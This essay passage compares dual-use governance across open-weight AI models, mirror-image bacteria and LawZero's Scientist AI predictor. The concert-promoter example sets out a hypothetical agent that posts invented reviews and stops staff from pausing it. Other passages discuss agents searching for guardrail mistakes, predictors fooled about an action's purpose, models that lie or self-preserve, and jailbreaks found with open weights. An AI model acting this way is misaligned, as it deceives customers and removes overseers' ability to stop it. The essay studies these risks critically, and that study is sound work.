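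In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) describes other Chinese research that used Llama models for policing, electronic warfare and combat simulations, and calls Meta's licence restrictions "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that people can modify released models for uses their developers never intended.

These papers show that the licence did not prevent military research. They are weaker evidence that Llama gave China's army an important advantage. China had other models by 2024, including its own, so Llama may have made little difference. The army's researchers may also have published their least sensitive work.

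Meta was also changing its position on military use. Days after the Reuters report, Meta's policy chief, Nick Clegg, was promoting Llama for American national security. Fortune (2024) called the timing awkward. Clegg argued that China would provide the world's standard open model if the United States did not.

### Open weights in 2026

Clegg's prediction has partly come true, since the best open-weight models are now Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated that in early December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

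OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full. Today, a company that withholds a model for that long can expect others to publish one about as capable in the meantime. Withholding the weights still gives defenders a few months to prepare, which may be valuable if they know what to prepare for.

Open weights can help researchers detect machine-written text and find weaknesses in models. Researchers used the small public version of GPT-2 to build GLTR, a program that highlights suspiciously predictable words. It raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting machine-written text from 54 to 72 per cent. In 2023 another team used Vicuna to find inputs that defeated its safeguards. Many of these inputs also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT, and the team told the companies before publishing. This shared weakness would have been much harder to find without the weights.

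Supporters of open research also hoped that the LLaMA leak would push companies to develop better safeguards. Shevlane and Dafoe had doubts about publication, but they recognised that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing and hold them to account. Some of these benefits are available without a full public release. OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 under contract, for example, but each agreement took long negotiations, and OpenAI decided who could take part. Critics who want to test a company's claims therefore have good reason to prefer weights they can get without its permission.

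The risks are also clearer than they were in 2019. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in attacks since September, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying illicit access to other models. Closed models therefore also contributed, and the agency did not say how many attacks depended on open weights.

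It also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, effective defences exist, but many organisations have not adopted them. Publishing another model will do little to change that, and it may well enable more attackers to exploit these organisations' weak security.

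## Mirror-image biology, where scientists dispute how early to stop

OpenAI and Meta tried to limit who could use models they had already built. Some biologists want to stop much earlier, before anyone builds a bacterium they fear, made entirely of mirror-image molecules. No such organism exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had once hoped to make one, argued that nobody ever should.

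### Mirror-image molecules and mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses only one. The amino acids that make up proteins are left-handed, and the building blocks of DNA are right-handed. Whether molecules in the body bind to one another depends largely on their shape, so an enzyme that breaks down an ordinary protein usually can't bind to its mirror image.

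That makes mirror-image molecules attractive as drugs, because they stay in the body longer and provoke a milder immune response. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes them, writes in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025) that dozens are in development as treatments for cancer, infections and other diseases. Mirror-image glucose might also make a good sweetener, since it tastes as sweet as the ordinary kind but the body can't turn it into energy. The World Health Organization does not consider the molecules themselves a focus of concern (*Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026).

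Unlike a mirror-image drug, a mirror bacterium could reproduce, so the properties that make the drug useful could make the bacterium very hard to stop. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to detect or fight it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Doctors might be able to treat some patients, but nobody could treat all the infected plants and animals in the wild.

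The evidence for this is indirect, because no mirror organism exists to study. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report behind the warning. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and probably wouldn't survive well. Zhu points out that some sugars on the surface of cells already occur in both mirror-image forms, so the immune system might respond more strongly to a mirror bacterium than to a mirror protein alone.

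Researchers could safely settle part of this disagreement by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror-image molecules. Adamala and colleagues support such tests, provided that nobody makes a mirror-image organism or its key precursors. The tests offer a rare chance to ease the Collingridge dilemma by learning about a technology's harms while it is still easy to stop.

### From a funded goal to a warning

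Most projects in the field have harmless aims. Chemists make larger mirror-image molecules to study them or turn them into drugs. Other researchers try to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts to find out how cells work. Neither kind of project could start an epidemic. But according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warns that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns.

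The people involved could not easily notice this. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, recalled that the chemists didn't know how far the cell builders had got, and the biologists didn't know how large the chemists' molecules had become. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting near Washington in February 2019, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists gathered to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. Glass, who was there, said that "everybody" thought the idea was cool.

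That year, the foundation funded a group of researchers whose stated aim was "to design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, puts the award at $4 million, while Asimov Press reports $3 million. Chinese, German and European funders also supported work on mirror biology.

In this case, the funder approved a grant that included both the dangerous end point and the word "safely". Chemists at Purdue University had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but the warning had little effect because the organisms seemed so remote. Glass also remembered that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was at the 2019 meeting. An honest description of a project's aims is not much use to reviewers who don't know enough to see what is wrong with those aims.

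The reassessment started with people outside the project. In 2019 the charity Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt became worried and in February 2022 took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake in them. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't find one either. By early 2024 a larger group was trying systematically to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

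Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, joined that group and changed her mind. She told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first. Glass said he started "feeling ill" as he went through the arguments, because his work of the past 20 years might have helped cause a catastrophe.

These reversals are fairly good evidence that the danger is plausible, because the people who changed their minds had funding and reputations to lose. They are weaker evidence of how likely the danger is, because the specialists were reasoning about the same hypothetical organism from much the same facts. Agreement among scientists who had run separate experiments would be stronger evidence.

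### A ban on aims or a ban on steps

Almost nobody now defends making a mirror bacterium. Even Zhu writes that it should be uncontroversial to prohibit anything, mirror-image or not, that could endanger human health or the environment. Scientists disagree about how far short of making a mirror bacterium research should stop.

Adamala and colleagues want funders and governments to rule out research "with the goal of creating mirror bacteria". They would allow no exception for an organism designed to survive only in the laboratory, because accidents happen and bacteria evolve. Once such an organism existed, others could also remove its safeguards or repeat the method without them.

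A rule about goals is easy to agree on, but it depends on what researchers say they are trying to do. Suppose two laboratories build the same mirror-image component, one as a step towards a mirror cell and the other to manufacture drugs. The rule would stop only the first, although others could use either laboratory's work in the same way. Adamala and colleagues therefore add a second rule, which would stop researchers from making some components close to a finished organism, whatever their intentions. They want no new restrictions on most other work with mirror-image molecules.

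The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. It would make mirror-image proteins. Zhu's laboratory has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016 and is still years away. A mirror ribosome could greatly speed up the search for new drugs, which chemists must otherwise make by slower methods. Adamala would stop at the mirror ribosome, because she thinks getting from there to a living organism would be fairly straightforward.

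Zhu disagrees. His group needed nearly four years to make a single mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell contains hundreds or thousands of different components, some of which nobody has characterised. Scientists can't even assemble an ordinary living cell from parts taken from existing cells. Zhu proposes waiting to review the rules until somebody does. He argues that a mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act.

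He also warns that if possibilities this remote justify a moratorium, so do dangers in chemistry, physics, computer science and many other fields. That is a fair objection to the general principle, but few of those dangers combine a specific mechanism with irreversible harm. Zhu compares an early ban to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. The comparison doesn't help his case much, because a city could switch off its current, while the harm from mirror life might be irreversible.

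In the RAND research institute's report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reject adjusting the rules as the science develops, because they see few reliable early warning signs and think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to start now on the work that takes time, including legislation, treaties and talks with China. They also want it to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so.

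Zhu's proposal does include a fairly good warning sign, since a laboratory that built the first living cell from parts would probably announce it. But his plan works only if governments can agree on rules and enforce them in the time between that cell and the first mirror cell. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, at which geneticists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms, the US National Institutes of Health took more than a year to issue guidelines. Those applied to one country, and mostly to research its government funded. A treaty that includes China would probably take much longer.

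Nobody knows how long the interval would be. In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that advances in synthetic biology and AI are bringing it closer, so Zhu's years of slow laboratory work may be a poor guide to the future pace.

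The formula for expected harm helps explain why informed people disagree so widely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a released mirror organism would kill a billion people, and that one laboratory's mirror ribosome would account for a tenth of the chance of that happening. If the probability of such a release is 1 in 10,000, the ribosome adds 10,000 expected deaths, a large harm to weigh against faster drug development. If the probability is 1 in a billion, it adds a tenth of a death, and the benefit of faster drug development easily outweighs the harm. No experiment so far can show which probability is closer to the truth.

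I would not treat that as a draw, however, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs.

Banning the research too early would delay some drugs, but chemists can make many of these in other ways, and governments could lift the ban later. If they imposed it too late, the mistake might be impossible to correct.

### What makes a line workable

A stopping point also has to work in practice. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and three colleagues (2025) call the *Science* warning "strong but incomplete" because it gave too little guidance on which earlier-stage research should continue. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the warning. The five worry that some readers will take it to permit everything short of a mirror organism, and that others will take it to forbid anything that might ever contribute to one,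 which could include most of biochemistry.

They want a line that everyone can recognise and that is drawn where it is for good reason. Their model is the line in gene editing between changing cells in a living patient and making changes that descendants inherit, which they say has held for 50 years. A rule that allowed editing only for "serious" disease would be much weaker, because people disagree about whether conditions such as deafness count.

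They discuss five possible lines for mirror biology:

| Possible line | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome built from scratch | Furthest from the danger | Blocks valuable research on ordinary proteins |
| A mirror ribosome | Easy to tell when someone has crossed it | Blocks a faster way to make mirror-image drugs |
| Mirror-image machinery enclosed as a cell | Clear, since there is no cell without an enclosure | Very close to a living organism |
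| A mirror cell that cannot reproduce | Most people see why reproduction matters | Little reason to build one except to go further |
| A mirror cell that cannot live outside the laboratory | Limits the harm from a simple escape | Safeguards can fail, and others can remove them |

Evans and colleagues don't formally endorse any of these, but suggest that building a mirror ribosome could be prohibited for now. Scientists and the public would reassess that limit as they learned more. This limit seems the best of the five, because it stops work well before anyone makes a living mirror cell while allowing most research on mirror-image molecules. It also applies to everyone who would build a mirror ribosome, whether for drugs or any other purpose.

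The gene-editing comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because a single violation involving mirror life could cause widespread harm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. The rule against such editing survived because the direct harm was confined to a few children. A clear line on mirror life therefore needs some way to detect attempts to cross it before they succeed, such as monitoring orders for specialised materials, which Adamala and colleagues suggest considering.

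The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a two-day workshop on these questions in September 2025. Their report, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), records participants' individual views rather than a collective position. James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up after the warning, wanted unambiguous technical milestones at which research would stop for review. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Ellington doubted that mirror bacteria would be dangerous but said a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

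Smith's fund paid for the workshop, and Zhu, who wants to build a mirror ribosome, declared competing interests in his article. Both sides therefore have a stake in where research should stop, though that doesn't make either wrong.

Alta Charo, a law professor who has worked on rules for gene editing, told the workshop that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. She also warned against careless definitions. Some bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s defined a fetus as beginning with the fertilised egg, and so unintentionally covered embryo research. A ban on "mirror biology" could similarly block useful drugs.

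### What funders and UNESCO have decided

Funders have mostly acted on the part everyone agrees about. Ornes reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies will not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. Renaissance Philanthropy announced a similar refusal in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, did not go as far, but added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

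UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. This is expert advice, and Charo noted that no mechanism exists to enforce it. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation issued a joint statement in 2026 that nobody should ever create such organisms. This is encouraging because RAND's strategy depends so much on China, but neither organisation is a government.

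None of this is a legal ban, but it seems to be working, since the scientists behind the warning told Ireland that they don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. However, the refusals do little to stop anyone from building a mirror ribosome. A company could build one with its own money and truthfully say that it only wanted to make drugs.

### Dual use research of concern

The United States already had a policy for research that others might misuse, and its history shows why biologists want to settle the question early. In 2011 two laboratories, one American and one Dutch, produced bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. Michael Imperiale, who then sat on the government's biosecurity advisory board, told the National Academies workshop that the government learned of the work when the researchers submitted their papers for publication. The board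 first advised giving the exact mutations only to people who needed them, then recommended publishing revised versions of both papers. The viruses already existed by then, so the board could only advise on who should read about them.

The US government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" in 2012 and a broader version in May 2024. The 2024 policy defines such research as life-science research that, on current understanding, can be "reasonably anticipated" to produce knowledge, products or technologies that people could misapply with little or no modification. The misuse must also pose a significant threat, for example to public health, crops, the environment or national security. An outcome is reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

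This is a sensible way to avoid reviewing everything, and it doesn't depend only on stated aims, since well-intentioned research can still fall under the policy. But it would probably not cover a mirror ribosome. Detailed review applies mainly to work with listed pathogens and toxins or with potential pandemic pathogens, and a ribosome is none of these. Turning one into an organism would also take far more than a minor modification. Experts disagree about whether that would ever happen, so a reviewer could reasonably judge it "highly unlikely" or not.

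A policy that includes the words "on current understanding" is also only as good as the choice of experts. In 2019 the experts who discussed mirror bacteria did not anticipate a catastrophe, so a reviewer who consulted them would have approved the work.

On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, until a new policy was ready. It also ended federal funding for such work in China and other countries of concern. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but it had issued no replacement when the deadline passed in September 2025. Universities therefore continued to use the 2024 definition as their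 reference point, alongside the order's pause.

The order didn't cover mirror biology either, because it concerned agents that can already cause disease. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, an analysis on the US Congress's website suggested that existing oversight might not be enough for mirror life and that new powers might be needed. Charo added that the government loses influence as federal funding shrinks, because grant conditions are one of its main ways of controlling research.

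### How far the comparison with AI goes

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a 2026 opinion column, gives five reasons why biologists held back when AI developers did not. The biologists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, and the field was small enough to coordinate. No government had staked its position on developing the capability first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

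Few of these conditions hold for leading AI developers, because billions of dollars are invested and governments see AI as a strategic race. Some could stop holding for mirror biology too. If mirror ribosomes became important for making drugs, companies would have a financial stake in the step just before the one everybody wants to prevent.

A more basic difference is that opponents of mirror life can name what they want to prevent. Mirror life would also bring few benefits that people couldn't get in other ways, so people would lose little by giving it up. The Transformer had no single end point of this kind, and stopping it in 2017 to prevent the harmful uses would also have prevented the useful ones.

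AI abilities also tend to improve by degrees, whereas a mirror ribosome either works or doesn't. Evans and colleagues consider a line weak if it is drawn at an arbitrary point on a continuous scale, and give the example of allowing experiments on animals only up to a certain intelligence. AI companies' capability thresholds can have the same weakness, especially when a company sets its own threshold and runs its own tests.

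AI funders could still use some of the biologists' methods. They could ask specialists in the possible harm to review a project before it starts, and could pay sceptics to look for mistakes, as Relman's group did. They could also attach conditions to a project's outputs instead of its aims. The release of model weights is a good point at which to set such a condition, because outsiders can easily tell when it has happened and the developer cannot reverse it.

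## LawZero's Scientist AI, a safety case limited to a predictor

Opponents of mirror life want research to stop before anyone creates a mirror organism, whereas LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, wants to keep making AI more capable but without the pursuit of goals, which it considers dangerous. The core of its proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and take no actions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, launched LawZero in June 2025. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he was responding to evidence that leading AI models lie, cheat and try to preserve themselves.

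In July 2026 LawZero published a safety case for the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that training is very unlikely to give the predictor dangerous goals of its own. The paper also lists what the argument does not cover, some of which LawZero is already working on.

### How the predictor works

The predictor takes a statement from a user and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the predictor returns 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next word, so its answer reflects what a person would probably write. People write to persuade, flatter and mislead, and a model that imitates them may pick up those aims.

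LawZero therefore wants to label the training data first. It would enter measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues consider what would happen if the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would start to repeat the claim, but the predictor would only learn more about the people who make it.

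During training, the predictor has to explain why people made these claims, and it must always allow for the possibility that a claim is true. This gives it practice in judging what is true about subjects such as politics, where the data contain few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that this practice will be enough, and they treat that assumption as still to be tested.

The ideal answer is the one a perfect reasoner would give after starting with broad assumptions that favour simple explanations and updating them on all the data. In the paper, a predictor is honest if it tries to match that answer and nothing else influences its own answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance because the data are incomplete.

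The rule about training matters most for safety. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do. He can make sure he is right by predicting defeat and then playing badly. An AI that earns rewards for correct forecasts could also learn to make its forecasts come true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that such an AI might prefer a world without people because it would be easier to predict.

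"Consequence invariance" means that training never rewards the effects of an answer. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of past data and score it only on how well it explains them. They can't reward it for pleasing users, as RLHF does, or pick the trained version whose forecasts turn out best after release. The formal definition uses a relabelling that swaps equally likely futures, for example by reversing the result of every future coin toss. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike, so nothing in training favours one of those futures over another.

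The predictor can still forecast what its own answers would do. If voters trusted it completely, whichever candidate it forecast to win an election might win because of the forecast. The program around the predictor, called the scaffold, therefore queries it about what would happen if a given forecast were published. If several forecasts would come true once published, the scaffold chooses one by written criteria, such as which would do the least harm.

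The scaffold also runs the guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the same predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work and a 30 per cent chance that releasing the 55 per cent figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

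### What the safety result bounds

Training starts from a random network and involves chance throughout, so it could produce many different predictors. The theorem limits the probability that it produces a dangerous one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. To define R, Bengio and colleagues sort the random networks that training could start from into groups with about the same prediction error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. I invented both figures because nobody can calculate the real ones directly.

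The proof takes a few lines once one assumes that C has some limit. Everything then depends on whether the two numbers are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in training directs the predictor towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users to let the chatbot seriously harm them all. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make all 10,000.

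They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. This caution is necessary because mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that failed to recognise emotional dependence as harmful might misjudge all 10,000 moments. The share of dangerous predictors would then be the share with that flaw, perhaps 1 in 100.

Bengio's spoken summary was more reassuring than the theorem. He told 80,000 Hours that the result protects people against anything a randomly initialised network could not do, and that not much evil can come from such a network. But the theorem compares the trained predictor with random networks that have about the same error. Hardly any random networks predict that well, and those that do would be very capable. If a tenth of them were dangerous, R would be at least 0.1, even though almost every random network is harmless.

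Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their claim by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. They also need two conditions that the theorem does not guarantee: the perfect reasoner must itself be safe behind the guardrail over a long series of answers, and the data must contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. The theorem uses the perfect reasoner's estimates to measure harm, so it does not cover dangers that cannot be inferred from the data.

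This is still much better than simply asserting that a predictor has no goals, because it identifies what would have to be true and gives critics something specific to dispute.

### What the case leaves out

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, LawZero says the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger and more capable agentic systems built on the predictor. It adds that it is now researching such systems. The paper also excludes questions designed to trick the predictor and situations where several predictors interact.

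The safety case leaves out misuse, which is a large omission because whoever controls the scaffold can change it. Bengio acknowledged that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that LawZero will need to restrict access.

The exclusions affect LawZero's first planned product, a guardrail for AI agents built by other companies. The announcement quotes a LawZero director who calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for this job. But an agent and its guardrail together make an agentic system, which the safety case does not cover. The paper also excludes the kind of trick questions an agent would ask when looking for ways past the guardrail. Bengio said that a "completely adversarial case is hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect.

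An early version might well be an existing language model that LawZero has trained further on its labelled data. Bengio said this would lose the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch. He thought training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. Wiblin recorded the interview in April 2026, when LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports a later award of C$300 million, which will pay for a lot of research but not for a full-scale model.

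The guardrail may still be useful. Wiblin remarked in the interview that Anthropic seemed to be using its Mythos model to monitor itself, and a separately designed predictor would be a more independent check. But evidence that the guardrail works will have to come from experiments.

### How a predictor becomes part of an agent

Suppose a promoter wants to sell out a concert by Friday. A short program could do the job in four steps:

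1. Ask a language model to suggest several actions.
2. For each one, ask the predictor how likely the concert is to sell out if the program takes that action.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Record what happened, and return to step 1.

With invented probabilities, the week might go like this:

| Day | Chance of selling out after each action | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wait, 10%; cut the price, 30%; email past customers, 35% | Email past customers |
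| Tuesday | Wait, 40%; buy advertisements, 50%; cut the price, 55% | Cut the price |
| Wednesday | Wait, 60%; buy advertisements, 70%; post invented reviews, 75% | Post invented reviews |
| Thursday | Wait, 80%; email again, 84%; stop staff from pausing the program, 86% | Stop staff from pausing the program |

Every probability the predictor gives could be accurate, since invented reviews do sell tickets and staff who noticed them might well pause the program. The predictor has no goals about the concert or about staying switched on, and nobody trained it on the effects of its answers. Yet the whole system pursues a goal, adapts to events and resists interruption, because step 3 turns predictions into choices.

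A guardrail could block Wednesday's and Thursday's actions if the designers had listed fraud and loss of human control as harms and the predictor estimated a large enough risk. Fornasiere and colleagues also hope that a public version might need only two restrictions, that users ask about facts and that they not ask how agents would behave. The questions in step 2 seem to satisfy both, because they are about what would follow from an action and not about what any person or machine would choose to do.

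LawZero knows about this problem. Bengio and colleagues note that a system can be agentic even if its predictor isn't, and Bengio described much the same procedure to 80,000 Hours. Wiblin replied that people had once criticised the plan because turning the predictor into an agent seemed too easy. Bengio now presents that ease as an advantage.

Making a good agent may be harder than the example suggests. Wiblin pointed out that, a year or two earlier, very knowledgeable AI models had struggled to use a web page and needed a lot of extra training before they could act well. In response, Bengio proposed training the predictor on records of what other agents did and what happened next, so that it could learn which actions work without receiving rewards for its own.

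### The tool AI debate

People were arguing about this long before Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers could build advanced AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A tool and an agent might both calculate which action best serves a goal, but the tool shows a person the result, with reasons and alternatives, while the agent carries out the action.

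In the concert example, Karnofsky's tool would stop after step 2 and give the promoter a ranked list. An honest promoter would cross out the invented reviews. This safeguard protects people only while somebody reads the list, understands it and is willing to reject options on it.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents. One reason he gave was that a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a competitor who removes that person will usually win. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to calculate next can learn faster than one that can't.

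Bengio concedes much of this in his answers to similar worries. On the economic point, he said that the world is demanding and building agents. When Wiblin asked whether predictors would be less intelligent because they can't run experiments, Bengio replied that a good predictor can estimate how much we would learn from an experiment. One could then build an agent on top of it to choose experiments, with a guardrail to stop harmful ones. That may be a good design, but it gets around the predictor's limitation by making the predictor part of an agent.

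LawZero's own plans are therefore some evidence for Branwen's view, but his argument does not show that all agents are equally dangerous. An agent that gets honest answers from a predictor without goals could be much safer than one that has learned to deceive its owners. Some users may also prefer to keep using a tool rather than an agent. A hospital, for example, might pay for a tool's second opinion on a diagnosis but still insist that a doctor decide on the treatment.

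### LawZero's plan for an agent

Bengio and colleagues first set out the design at length in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to the race to build agents, with three main uses: helping scientists with their research, acting as a guardrail for other AI systems, and helping people work out how to build even more powerful AI safely.

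Agents were therefore part of the plan from the start, but mostly as something for the predictor to check or study. By April 2026 Bengio was describing an agentic Scientist AI as the next step after the guardrail. He said he could have explained the project better, since his talks had focused on predictors without goals. The July paper makes a safety case only for the predictor and leaves agents to future work.

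In the planned agent, one neural network would predict both which actions would achieve the user's goal and which would cause harm. Bengio worries that an agent trained separately could find and exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Training both parts together would let developers stop the agent from relying on cases where the guardrail's predictions are uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics would give the agent a similar guarantee, but the July paper does not include that proof.

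LawZero's main reply to worries about agency is that the agency would be in explicit code that people can inspect. This is an advantage over a goal hidden among billions of learned numbers. An inspector could find the promoter's goal in the concert program within minutes, and could insist on a log of every question and a limit on spending. But the inspector would find no mention of invented reviews in the program's four steps. The goal and the rule for choosing actions are in the code, but the actions also depend on the suggestions and the predictor's answers. Inspection also helps only with code that inspectors can see. If LawZero released the predictor's weights, anyone could write a different scaffold without showing it to them.

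An outside critic who responded to the 2025 paper pointed out that even an ideal predictor could be a key component of an unsafe agent. The critic also expected a smarter agent to fool a less capable predictor about the purpose of its actions. Bengio agrees that this could happen, but he thinks a guardrail needs less computing power than a general agent because it specialises in predicting harm.

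The same critic objected that a predictor which ignores the effects of its own answers will make worse predictions. The July paper largely meets this objection, because the scaffold estimates what would happen if it released a given answer. But Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

Checking that a system has no preferences is also hard. Bengio and colleagues concede that testing a finished predictor from the outside can't easily certify consequence invariance. An assessor would need to see how LawZero trained it.

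Other critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio expects that, if it succeeds, it will reason better than today's models. Companies would then have a reason to adopt it whether or not they cared about safety, as they did with RLHF.

### Which parts of the case carry over

| Part of the safety case | In an agent built on the predictor |
|---|---|
| Separating facts from claims | Carries over if new information gets the same labels |
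| Never rewarding the effects of answers | Carries over only if nobody trains the predictor on the agent's results |
| A small share of dangerous predictors | Needs a new estimate, because the system around the predictor has changed |
| A perfect reasoner would be safe behind the guardrail | Needs a new argument |
| Withholding an answer is safe | Often fails, because doing nothing can be dangerous |

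The first two parts describe how LawZero makes the predictor, so they still hold if it builds an agent around a finished predictor without changing the predictor. But there will be an incentive to change it, because an agent produces a steady supply of examples of what worked, and the obvious way to improve the agent is to reward whatever led to those successes. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the predictor this way would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove. A company that kept whichever version of the predictor earned the most money would also create some of that pressure, even if its training code followed the rules.

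The other parts depend on how people use the predictor, and an agent changes that in several ways. The case for a small R depends on the claim that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In an agent, the scaffold can supply the coordination. The predictor only has to make scattered mistakes, and the scaffold will find the ones that help it reach its goal.

If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, a person who innocently proposes ten harmful actions has about a 1 per cent chance of getting one approved. A program that tries 10,000 will get about ten through. The honest one-off mistakes that LawZero excluded from its case therefore matter much more when an agent can search for them. Bengio's plan to keep the agent away from uncertain cases is meant to prevent this, but it won't help where the guardrail is confident and wrong.

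Small risks can also add up, even without any mistakes. Bengio and colleagues point out that many individually acceptable answers could combine into a larger harm. Suppose each action is allowed to raise the odds of a disaster by at most 1 per cent. If the increases compound, 1,000 actions could raise the odds about 21,000-fold, from one in a million to roughly 2 per cent. An assessor would need a limit on the agent's total risk as well as on each action. The July paper suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leaves the details to later work.

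The last row of the table matters most for agents that control something in the physical world. A predictor can usually withhold its output without causing damage, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't simply stop choosing actions. Its designers would have to specify a fallback, such as pulling over, and show that it is safe.

The safety case for the predictor would therefore save some work in making one for an agent that uses it. Assessors would have reason to think that one important component had no hidden goals, but they would still have to examine everything the agent does with the predictor's answers.

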